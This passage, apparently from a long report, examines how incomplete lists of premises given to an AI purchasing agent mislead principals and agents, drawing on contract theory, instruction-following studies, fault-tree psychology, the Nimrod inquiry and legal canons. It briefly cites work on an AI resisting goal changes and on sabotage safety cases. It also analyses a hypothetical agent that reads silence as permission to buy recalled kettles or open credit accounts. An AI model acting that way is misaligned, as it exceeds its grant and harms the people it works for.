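Whichever model is right, somebody else's description of the business may include the premise that the manager's lacks, which supports Dewar's advice to show the list to a newcomer. The manager can also limit the damage without knowing what will cause it, by making the grant expire sooner or lowering the cap. If the cap were $5,000 instead of $20,000, two agents that both reorder kettles would buy at most $10,000 worth, instead of $36,000, before somebody noticed the boxes. The drawback is that the retailer would have to place smaller orders more often.

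### When no finite description is enough

In his survey of the field, *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) lists three reasons economists give for gaps in contracts: the parties can't foresee every event, writing them all down costs too much, or a court couldn't verify them. An event may also be impossible to describe even though everyone foresees it. This is the closest match in economics to an unarticulable premise.

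Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete Written Contracts*, treat a written contract as an algorithm that takes a state of the world and computes what the parties must do. They found that this restriction doesn't by itself make contracts incomplete, partly because under fairly general conditions a finite contract can come as close as the parties like to the ideal one.

Suppose the ideal order is always twice the week's sales, and sales vary between 0 and 500 kettles. Instead of a formula, the manager writes a table with ten rows, each covering a range of 50 sales and giving the middle order for that range. The agent's order is then never more than 50 kettles off. With 100 rows, it is never more than five off. A table with enough rows can closely match almost any relationship between sales and orders.

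Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, set out to find a case where the staircase fails. Each state in their model has an endless list of features, and a contract can mention only finitely many. They construct an event Z with this property for every event A that a finite description can pick out:

μ(Z | A) = μ(Z), where 0 < μ(Z) < 1

Here μ is probability. Let Z be "the retailer would regret this order", and suppose Z holds for 5 per cent of orders. Then it also holds for 5 per cent of large orders, 5 per cent of small ones, and 5 per cent of large August orders for toasters from new suppliers. No line in the record would help, and in their model the best finite contract is no contract at all. They compare such events to obscenity, which Justice Potter Stewart couldn't define, though he said "I know it when I see it".

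The result needs unusual mathematics, including probabilities that don't add up in the normal way over infinitely many separate events. Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that no model can produce a perfectly undescribable event without such mathematics, so their work can be read as a reason to doubt that these events exist. Either way, the buyer's judgement isn't perfectly undescribable, because a rule about a single day's sales would catch some of the orders the buyer would question, and the manager can add another rule later.

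### Promising an outcome instead of describing events

Perhaps the parties don't need to describe events in advance. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can forecast their possible gains and losses, and the probability of each, can write a contract about those and fill in the physical details later.

Tirole illustrates this with a research unit that hopes to invent something for a client. Neither side can describe the invention in advance, but both know that it would be worth $100,000 to the client. They agree that the unit will present a technique, which the client can either buy for $70,000 or refuse and pay nothing. They also agree never to renegotiate. The client will buy a useful technique, because it gains $30,000 by doing so, and refuse a useless one. The contract works as well as one that describes the invention in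 full.

This result depends on the ban on new deals. If the two sides can renegotiate and would split the gains equally, the client refuses the useful technique, pretends it is worthless, and then buys it for $50,000. The unit expects this and puts in less effort. In this example, no contract can promise the unit more than half the value if the parties can renegotiate.

Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, considers a buyer and seller with n possible future trades, only one of which will turn out to be worth making. If they can't rule out renegotiation, then as n grows, even the best long-term contract does no better than having no contract until the right trade is known. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, also answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that rigorously explains why contracts are incomplete.

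Maskin and Tirole replied that, when the parties dislike risk, a fine of random size can deter the person who might pay it while being worth nothing to the person who would receive it, so neither gains by provoking a false dispute. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) repeats the claim that risk-averse parties do as well as if they could describe every contingency, even when they can renegotiate. The two camps also disagree about whether courts would enforce a ban on new deals that both sides want. Tirole has an imaginary defender of complete contracts point out that courts send people to prison even when this benefits nobody afterwards.

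A grant to an AI agent mostly avoids the renegotiation problem. The agent doesn't own the kettles or bargain for a share of the profit, so the manager can change the grant without buying its consent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cautions that an AI system and its designer share a goal only in principle, and that they may work against each other if the stated goal differs from the real one. A powerful system might even resist a change of goal unless someone had, in effect, bought it out.

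Maskin and Tirole's assumptions fit the grant less well. Their parties both find out what has happened and fill in the details before anyone acts. In the research contract, the client looks at the technique and says yes or no. A manager who did the same would be approving every order, which the grant was meant to avoid. The parties must also know the possible losses, but a manager who has never thought about recalls may assume that a bad order costs at most its price. If a recalled kettle burns down a customer's kitchen, it will cost far more. Maskin and Tirole don't claim that people have such foresight. They think economists need a better theory of limited rationality.

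The retailer can still use part of the idea. The manager could write "no order should leave us with goods we can't sell", choose suppliers that accept cancellations within 24 hours, and review the day's orders each evening. A manager who saw kettles ordered twice would discover the second agent without having foreseen it.

### What each line costs

The manager may leave out even premises that somebody has thought of, because writing them down takes work. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) derive the gaps in contracts from the cost of describing things. The best contract may then have two kinds of gap. It is rigid if the parties' duties don't vary enough with circumstances, and it leaves discretion if it doesn't specify their behaviour in enough detail. "Order 500 kettles whenever stock is low" is rigid, because the order is the same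 the week before Christmas as the week after. "Keep enough kettles in stock" leaves the agent discretion over how many to buy and when. A longer instruction could reduce both gaps, but it would take more work to write.

*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008), a later model of people who deal with each other repeatedly, makes the cost of writing a contract proportional to its detail. The parties can write provisions for different events in advance or make a separate contract each time. For the manager, making a separate contract each time would mean approving each order individually, which takes little work if orders are rare and a great deal if there are hundreds.

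Two results suggest that records will stay incomplete even though a language model can now draft fifty premises in a minute. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2023), in *Optimally Coarse Contracts*, show that if telling actions apart has any cost when the parties write the contract, the best contract mentions only finitely many actions from a continuous range. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the cost of reading a clause matters as much as the cost of writing it. Someone at the retailer has to read the fifty premises and throw out the silly ones, and the agent then has to check the rest before every order.

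A simple rule is to add a premise if the loss it should prevent is greater than what it costs to write and check:

p × L × d > w + n × c

Here p is the chance that the premise fails while the grant is in force, L is the loss if the agent orders anyway, and d is the chance that the check catches the failure. Writing the line costs w, and checking it costs c for each of n orders. Suppose the restocking grant lasts three months and covers 100 orders. The figures below are invented.

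| Premise to add | p | L | d | Loss prevented | Writing | Checking 100 orders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No product is under recall | 4% | $15,000 | 90% | $540 | $20 | $50 | $470 |
| The warehouse is open | 10% | $4,000 | 95% | $380 | $20 | $10 | $350 |
| Nobody else is ordering for these shelves | 2% | $18,000 | 80% | $288 | $40 | $100 | $148 |
| There is no strike at the port | 3% | $2,000 | 50% | $30 | $20 | $50 | −$40 |

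The manager should add the first three lines and leave out the one about a strike, even though it would be true and relevant. The first three are worth $968 together, and adding the fourth would reduce the total to $928.

The values of p are guesses, but a bad guess often leads to the same decision. The recall line would still pay for itself if the true chance were 1 per cent, since it would prevent $135 of losses for $70. The rule can't help with a premise that nobody has thought of, because there is no row for it.

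### How many lines can an agent follow?

The rule treats each line separately, but a long record may make the agent worse at following all of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on instructions to language models. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. They stated some requirements, left out the rest, and had a program or another model check which ones the answers met. On a sample, the checking models agreed with people 95.6 per cent of the time.

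The models often met requirements that nobody had stated, doing so more than 98 per cent of the time in 41.1 per cent of cases. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7 per cent, and much lower, at 22.9 per cent, for conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances. A travel adviser, for example, should mention a visa or warn about the weather only on some trips. Many of the retailer's premises are also conditional. A recall matters for one order in hundreds, so the agent is less likely to allow for it unprompted than to format its report well.

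When Yang and colleagues left out requirements that developers had written into their own instructions, the models still guessed 65.2 per cent of them. People therefore seem to spend much of their effort on lines that change nothing, and a manager could do better by testing what the agent does without a line before adding it. The test needs repeating when the model changes. One update of GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, when nobody had asked for this.

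Stating everything didn't work either. When the instructions contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Some requirements conflicted, such as being easy to skim and following other layout rules, but accuracy on many others fell for no obvious reason.

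For GPT-4o, this comes to about three quarters of a percentage point per extra line (13.7 points over 18 lines). If a record would prevent $10,000 of losses when followed perfectly, then at the same rate each new line would cost about $76 in missed checks elsewhere. Adding a line that gained a net $50 on its own would therefore make the record worse.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were writing text rather than buying stock, so the retailer shouldn't treat 19 lines as a limit for a current agent. It can measure the effect by running 100 simulated orders, each with one failed premise, first with four lines in the record and then with forty. It can also reduce the number of premises the agent has to track by having ordinary software check the measurable ones. For example, a program can compare every order with the recall list, and adding lines to the record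 about other premises won't make that check less reliable.

Yang and colleagues also used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state. Its instructions were 41 to 45 per cent shorter than the originals and raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.8 per cent on average. The program scored answers against all 20 requirements, including the ones it left out of the instructions. A manager could keep a long list for testing the agent and give the agent a shorter one to work from.

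### Filling the gaps from law and custom

People work under incomplete contracts all the time without causing many disasters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase.

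The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but it includes implied terms that come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they can leave a great deal out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that would fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way, by predicting whether the community would judge an action wrongful and counting that judgement against the action.

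They think giving the system a list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they don't suggest it. If the boxes contain medical equipment for people with serious injuries, nobody would mind the robot breaking the vase. But if the patients believe the vase is sacred, breaking it may again be wrong. The robot would have to judge what people would think in the circumstances, as a worker does.

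This would deal with the recall very well. An agent that came across the notice could work out, without a line in the record, what customers, courts and other shopkeepers think of a shop that keeps buying dangerous kettles. Training also gives language models far more information about such judgements than anyone could have written into a reward function in 2018, so the proposal is more practical now.

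Custom is less useful when the agent lacks a local fact, such as the date of the warehouse repairs. The retailer may also want something custom doesn't require, such as avoiding a supplier that once treated it badly.

Sometimes the community hasn't decided what is acceptable. A shop might sell a kettle that another country has recalled because of a plug that isn't used in the shop's own country. It might be reasonable to keep selling the kettle, though other shopkeepers might disagree. A human clerk could take the question to the manager, who could take it to a lawyer if enough money was at stake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions to settle such cases.

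## Does an incomplete record reassure the principal falsely?

Whatever the agent can work out from law and custom, the manager still has to decide how closely to watch its orders. That depends on how often the manager expects problems that the record doesn't cover. A manager who guesses too low will check too little. Psychologists have studied a very similar guess about cars that won't start.

### Lists with branches missing

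In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their diagram.

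Removing a branch from a tree diagram doesn't change why cars fail, so people shown a pruned tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of that share people added.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been on the pruned tree | What it was | Part of the needed increase |
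|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People reassigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. When the students' tree omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

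The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41 per cent of the needed increase and the students made only 16 per cent with the same branches missing. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could be due to chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. An experienced buyer is probably better than a new manager at judging what a record lacks, but still can't do it reliably.

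People missed most of what had been removed even though the instructions warned them that the branches on their diagram "probably don't cover all possibilities", the kind of general warning a careful manager might put at the top of a record. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall than did people who saw the full one.

The 46.8 per cent is the total that the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and "other", not a figure from repair records, and that group may have given the named branches too much. The experiment shows that the two groups can't both be right, but it didn't measure how often cars fail for unlisted reasons.

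Errors of this size would matter to the retailer. Suppose 20 orders a year would go wrong without the agent's checks, and the checks stop every one that breaks a listed premise. A manager who thinks unlisted causes account for 14 per cent of the bad orders will expect about three to get through. If the true share is 47 per cent, about nine will get through.

### Why the missing causes get so little weight

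Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people don't think of a cause unless it is in front of them.
- **Ambiguity:** people think of the cause, but count it under one of the listed branches.
- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

If people underestimate what a list omits because they find the list credible, their error is fairly sensible, since a short list from an expert is some evidence that little else matters. Russo and Kolzow tested this by giving people more and less credible cover stories, and looked separately at which causes people came up with and how they sorted them. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity made it worse. Credibility caused none of the error, although people had clear expectations about what a credible fault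 tree looks like.

Telling readers that a busy manager wrote the record in five minutes may therefore do little good. Still, a laboratory cover story is weaker than a colleague's reputation, so trust may matter more at the retailer than it did in the experiment. Ambiguous premises are also a danger there. A manager who thinks of recalls might assume that "the supplier is trading normally" covers them, when the agent tests that premise only by checking for late deliveries.

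The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, rather than an alternative A, is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The support s of a description is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because naming each part brings more evidence to mind. For example, "a car crash, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" brings more to mind than "an accident".

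Suppose an order goes wrong and the manager wonders whether something outside the record caused it. The support figures in this table are invented.

| How the manager pictures the causes | Support for causes in the record | Support for causes outside it | Judged chance that the cause was outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The usual problems" or "something else" | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Each of the four premises failing, or "something else" | 80 | 20 | 20% |
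| Each of the four premises failing, or a recall, a duplicate order, a closed warehouse or "something else" | 80 | 60 | 43% |

The shop is the same in every row. Writing out the four premises lowers the manager's estimate of the chance of an outside cause from 29 to 20 per cent, though the manager has learned nothing new about outside causes. Naming three of those causes raises it to 43 per cent. The last figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because an imaginative manager could keep listing causes under "something else" until they seemed to explain nearly everything.

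If naming hazards makes them seem more likely, as support theory predicts, a partial record may not reassure people at first. A manager who reads four ways for an order to fail may worry more than one who has no list. People with pruned trees were less worried than people with full ones, but that doesn't show how they would compare with people who had no tree. The reassurance probably comes later, when the agent reports that all four checks have passed and the manager has only "something else" left to worry about, which has very little support.

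The formula predicts the direction of the error better than its size. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers a different explanation, that people first give every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each category would start at 14 per cent in a list of seven and 25 per cent in a list of four, so "Other" would start about 11 points higher on a pruned car tree. The actual rises were 6, 15 and 16 points, so the explanation is roughly right about their size. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment on this effect, supported it but found it more dependent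 on context than expected.

If people do start from equal shares, a longer record will reassure them merely by being longer. The unlisted causes start at 20 per cent when the record lists four premises and "anything else", but at 5 per cent when it lists 19 premises, even if the 15 extra premises are trivial.

Both theories suggest that listing some of the missing causes separately would help. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of the car tree seemed more important when it was split into two. This may be partly why a premortem lowers confidence, since it replaces a vague "something could go wrong" with particular disasters.

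### Does writing the record make its author more modest?

People in the fault-tree experiments were reading a list somebody else had made. Writing can have the opposite effect. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower than they had at first.

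Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings rose again when people read an expert's explanation and rated their new understanding, so the task hadn't simply made them less confident in general. The drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities or the plots of films. People apparently mistake familiarity with a device such as a lock for knowledge of how it works.

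However, a manager who writes a record is listing assumptions rather than explaining them. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues (2013) compared the two activities in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. People who were asked to explain step by step how a political policy would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and took more moderate positions. Neither happened when people listed their reasons for favouring or opposing the policy. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) later replicated the drop in self-rated understanding but not the moderation, so the drop is the safer result.

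Writing down four premises is more like listing reasons than explaining how ordering works. Writing out how an order gets from a low stock count to a shelf would probably do more to make the manager modest. The till reports a sale, the agent counts what is left and places an order, the supplier loads a truck, and the truck goes to a warehouse. The manager may then realize that they can't say which warehouse, or who else can place an order.

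So writing a record plausibly makes a manager less confident, as long as they have to explain something, while reading it reassures other people. The manager remembers getting stuck, but a colleague who takes over the grant sees only four tidy lines. However, these experiments didn't compare the writer and the reader of the same list. Three months later, the manager may also be in the same position as the colleague, remembering the four lines but not the doubts.

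### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

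The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the safety case contained several false statements about the area where the fire began.

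| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment there would detect and put out a fire | There was no such equipment there |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006, aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight |

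The safety case also failed to identify a danger from a valve just in front of this area. The valve could release fuel, which could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again. The RAF had already seen the valve release fuel during refuelling.

The hot duct was on the list as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and 30 per cent unclassified. The Nimrod case therefore resembles the fault-tree experiments less closely than it might seem, because the people relying on the safety case could have found the fatal hazard in it and seen that its assessment was unfinished.

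QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the Ministry's project team did not read them carefully. At handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were still open. The review found that the Ministry and QinetiQ were "lulled into a false sense of security". The project team later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". The Military Aviation Authority adds that the false claim about fire protection could have discouraged anyone from thinking further about a fire.

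Aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base can't have taken much comfort from the document, because very few of them knew it existed. They also had no chance to correct it, although any of them could have explained that the duct stayed hot during flight.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that safety cases of this kind had become "positively dangerous". It is harder to tell how much of the danger came from the Nimrod's paperwork. The people who prepared it already assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This was one reason they did the work badly, and they might have been just as complacent without a safety case. The review also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, so the Nimrod is evidence only against careless records. The sign-off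 probably did some harm of its own by making an old assumption look like the result of an investigation.

A record of premises can mislead its readers. A manager may write "No product is under recall" as an assumption, but a colleague who reads it later may think somebody checked. The manager could prevent this by noting beside each line who last checked it and when, or "never checked" if nobody has.

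### Writing down the doubts

Despite the accident, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommends renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and having operators help write them. Haddon-Cave endorses advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where work remains to be done.

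Some recent AI safety cases record their weaknesses in more detail. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. It uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which involves looking for defeaters, or reasons a claim in the argument might be false. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so could improve the safety case. They also proposed ways to choose which defeaters to investigate first and to explain the remaining uncertainty to executives.

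Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2025) went further in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*. They outlined how a company might argue that an AI agent doing research for it would not sabotage the work. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at a debate game.
2. An agent that is good at this game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest once it is in use.
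4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The paper then sets out research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was convincing. An executive who reads it can hardly mistake it for proof that the agent is safe. But these two papers propose ways of writing about doubt and don't measure whether they help readers judge the risk better.

The fault-tree experiments suggest that specific doubts are more worth writing down than general ones. "This list may be incomplete" is true of every record and probably changes very little, since a similar warning did little for people with a pruned tree. "Nobody has asked whether other departments' software can place orders" gives the reader something to picture and a question to ask. The manager can't write such a note about a premise that nobody has thought of, but can still record where they looked. "I asked the buyer and the accounts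 team, but nobody at the warehouse" would send a colleague to the warehouse, where the missing premise is.

Presentation may matter too. Haddon-Cave repeats Kelly's warning that elaborate coloured charts of a safety argument give people "a warm sense of over-confidence". A screen with four green ticks beside every order could have a similar effect. Adding a fifth line in grey that reads "recalls: not checked" would at least make it clear that not everything had been checked.

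### From car trouble to purchasing agents

None of these studies tested principals who keep a record of assumptions for an AI agent, but a manager reading such a record does much the same thing as a student reading a pruned tree. The safest finding to apply here is that people underestimate the causes a list leaves out, since it held for both students and mechanics and in later experiments.

It is less certain that the manager would then behave differently. The students lost nothing by being wrong, while the manager suffers from bad orders and can learn from them. But the manager can learn only from failures that somebody notices, and a recalled kettle may go unnoticed until it overheats.

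Flood protection shows what can happen when people act on partial reassurance. Research that Slovic and colleagues cite found that dams and levees gave people a false sense of security and encouraged them to build on land that could still flood. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

A manager could make the same mistake by raising the spending cap because the agent now checks its premises. Suppose that without a record the retailer has eight bad orders a year at $10,000 each, $80,000 in all. The record prevents half of them, which cuts the loss to $40,000. The manager then raises the cap from $20,000 to $50,000, and the average bad order now costs $25,000. The four remaining bad orders cost $100,000, so the retailer loses more than it did without the record, even though the record works.

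A retailer with many managers could test for false reassurance by giving some of them the grant with no record, others the four-line record, and the rest the same record with its known gaps named, and counting how many orders each manager chose to inspect. A single manager can have someone closely check 50 random orders for problems that the record does not cover. Finding three would show that unlisted causes are common, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because about 78 per cent of such samples would miss a problem that affects one order in 200.

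## When do people and courts read a list as permitting what it omits?

The agent reads the same four lines as the manager, and on a closed reading it assumes that whatever they leave out doesn't matter. An agent that has seen the recall notice then gets from the record's silence to a permission in two steps:

1. The manager didn't list recalls, so it doesn't matter to the manager whether the kettle is under recall.
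2. Since it doesn't matter, I may order the kettles either way.

Nobody decided to let the agent buy recalled kettles, but it now believes that it may.

Let W be "the manager wants this order", and p₁ to p₄ the listed premises. The open and closed readings are then:

Open: W → (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ p₄)

Closed: W ↔ (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ p₄)

On either reading, the agent should stop if a listed premise fails. On the closed reading, the four premises are also sufficient, so no other fact can make the order unwanted. On the open reading, the agent needs a further reason to think the manager wants the order. It usually has one, since the manager made the grant and nothing seems wrong, but the recall notice removes that reason.

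Inferring "I may" from "it doesn't matter" looks harmless here because the grant already covers kettle orders. It is much less safe when the action lies outside the grant. For example, an agent might find no payment instructions in the record, conclude that the manager doesn't mind how it pays, and open a credit account with a new supplier. Even if the manager has no view about credit accounts, that doesn't authorize the agent to open one. The agent would need a further rule that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. That rule generally applies to citizens under the criminal law, but not to people spending someone else's money.

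### What people infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* summarizes the maxims of quantity as requiring a speaker to give neither less nor more information than the exchange needs. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

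People learn to judge omissions early. Stanford News (2017) reported that six- and seven-year-olds, and under some conditions four-year-olds, could tell when an adult gave them information that was true but misleadingly incomplete.

The reader of the reference can infer so much from its silence about philosophy because the teacher must have an opinion of the student's philosophy and knows that the reader wants it. If the student's swimming coach had written the same letter, that silence would mean nothing. The manager is more like the coach when it comes to recalls. The manager's silence suggests that the manager wasn't thinking that a recall would matter, but the agent can conclude that the manager thinks a recall wouldn't matter only by assuming that the manager had considered the question.

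The other half of the maxim, that speakers shouldn't give more information than the listener needs, also counts against the closed reading. Speakers leave out whatever the listener will take for granted. Searle's customer doesn't ask for a hamburger free of solid plastic. So an omission can mean that something is unimportant or too obvious to mention, and the listener has to work out which. It helps to ask which wish would be more surprising. For example, a manager who wanted the shop to go on buying a dangerous kettle would expect to have to say so.

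### Why the closed reading works for databases

Raymond Reiter, who also found the shortcut for the frame problem, gave the closed-world assumption its name in 1978. If D is what the database contains, the assumption adds the negation of every simple fact that D doesn't imply:

CWA(D) = D ∪ {¬A : A is a simple fact and D ⊬ A}

An airline that serves 100 airports could fly 9,900 direct routes (100 × 99, counting each direction separately). If it flies 300, its database needs only those 300 entries, and a program can infer that the airline doesn't fly the other 9,600. That inference is safe because the airline decides which routes it flies and employs people to enter every one.

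The retailer can make the same assumption about its catalogue. If the catalogue doesn't list the toaster, the shop doesn't sell it. A record of premises is different because nobody is responsible for entering every fact that matters to the manager, and nobody could enter them all. An agent that treats the record like a catalogue assumes that anything the manager didn't write down is false.

The assumption can also fail when the information is vague. Suppose the only message on file is "the maker is recalling either the kettle or the toaster". This doesn't imply that the kettle is being recalled, so the program adds that it isn't. It does the same for the toaster, and the two additions together contradict the message.

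### What courts infer from a list

Lawyers call the closed reading *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that expressing one thing excludes another. It is one of the canons, or rules of thumb, that courts use to interpret statutes and contracts.

Under the canon, whatever a list of permissions omits is forbidden, while whatever a list of restrictions omits is allowed. A museum ticket valid for "the galleries and the garden" doesn't admit you to the tower, but a sign reading "no dogs or cats" seems to let you bring a parrot. The restocking grant is a permission, so reading it as complete rules out the credit account. The record lists conditions on using that permission, so reading it as complete lets the agent buy the recalled kettles.

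Courts sometimes have good reason to treat a list as complete. In *Arellano v. McDonough* (2023), a veteran who had missed the one-year deadline for applying asked the U.S. Supreme Court to backdate his disability benefits to his discharge. The statute sets a default starting date "unless specifically provided otherwise" and then lists 16 detailed exceptions. Congress had strongly implied that the list was complete, so the Court treated it as exhaustive and refused to add another exception to make the result fairer.

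Without words like these, courts are more cautious. In *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), an oil company refused to employ Echazabal because the chemicals at its refinery might damage his liver. Disability discrimination law let employers turn away people who would endanger "other individuals in the workplace". Echazabal argued that by mentioning danger to others, Congress had ruled out danger to oneself as a reason. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because Congress had written only that an employer's standards "may include" danger to others.

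The U.S. Supreme Court explained the limit of the canon in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003). A 1992 statute required the Commissioner of Social Security to assign retired miners, by October 1, 1993, to coal companies that would then pay for their health benefits. The Commissioner made some assignments late. The statute let the Commissioner correct a mistaken assignment after the deadline, and the companies argued that it therefore ruled out making a first assignment that late.

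The Court rejected this argument, saying that a list excludes an unlisted case only if Congress probably "considered the unnamed possibility and meant to say no to it". Nothing suggested that Congress had foreseen late assignments. A senator who explained the bill before the vote assumed that the only unassigned miners would be those whose former employers had gone out of business. As late as 1995, the Commissioner led Congress to believe that all the possible assignments had been made in time.

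The omissions from the manager's record fail this two-part test in different ways. The manager never considered a second purchasing agent, and presumably never consciously considered a recall. The manager deliberately left out the warehouse repairs, but not because deliveries to a closed building were acceptable. So even a deliberate omission may not mean that the fact is irrelevant.

The majority in *Barnhart* reasoned that if Congress had meant something as odd as letting a missed deadline cancel the Commissioner's power, it would have said more. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the deadline alone was enough to end the power. Lawyers can therefore reasonably disagree about which intention would have been odd, but it is harder to see how anyone could disagree about that in the kettle example.

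### How much evidence is silence?

The agent can work out roughly how far the manager's silence should change its mind. Let M be "a recall matters to the manager", and let r be the chance that a manager to whom recalls matter would have listed them. If a manager who doesn't care about recalls never lists them, then:

P(M | silence) = P(M)(1 − r) / [P(M)(1 − r) + 1 − P(M)]

Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that a recall matters. If a manager who cared about recalls would have listed them nine times in ten (r = 0.9), their absence from the list should lower that to 47 per cent. But if the chance is only two in a hundred (r = 0.02), the agent should still be almost 90 per cent sure. The closed reading amounts to assuming that r is 1, so that leaving recalls off the list proves they don't matter.

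For a tacit premise, r is low because people seldom write down what they don't have in mind. Silence is therefore weak evidence that the agent may ignore the premise. Silence is stronger evidence when somebody has gone through a checklist. If the manager worked from a form with a line for recalls and left it blank, the agent has some reason to think the omission was deliberate, although a busy manager may just have skipped it.

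Courts are reluctant to draw conclusions from what Congress leaves out, even though Congress has committees and professional drafters. An agent has even less reason to draw them from a short instruction that a manager wrote in a hurry.

### The law of agency

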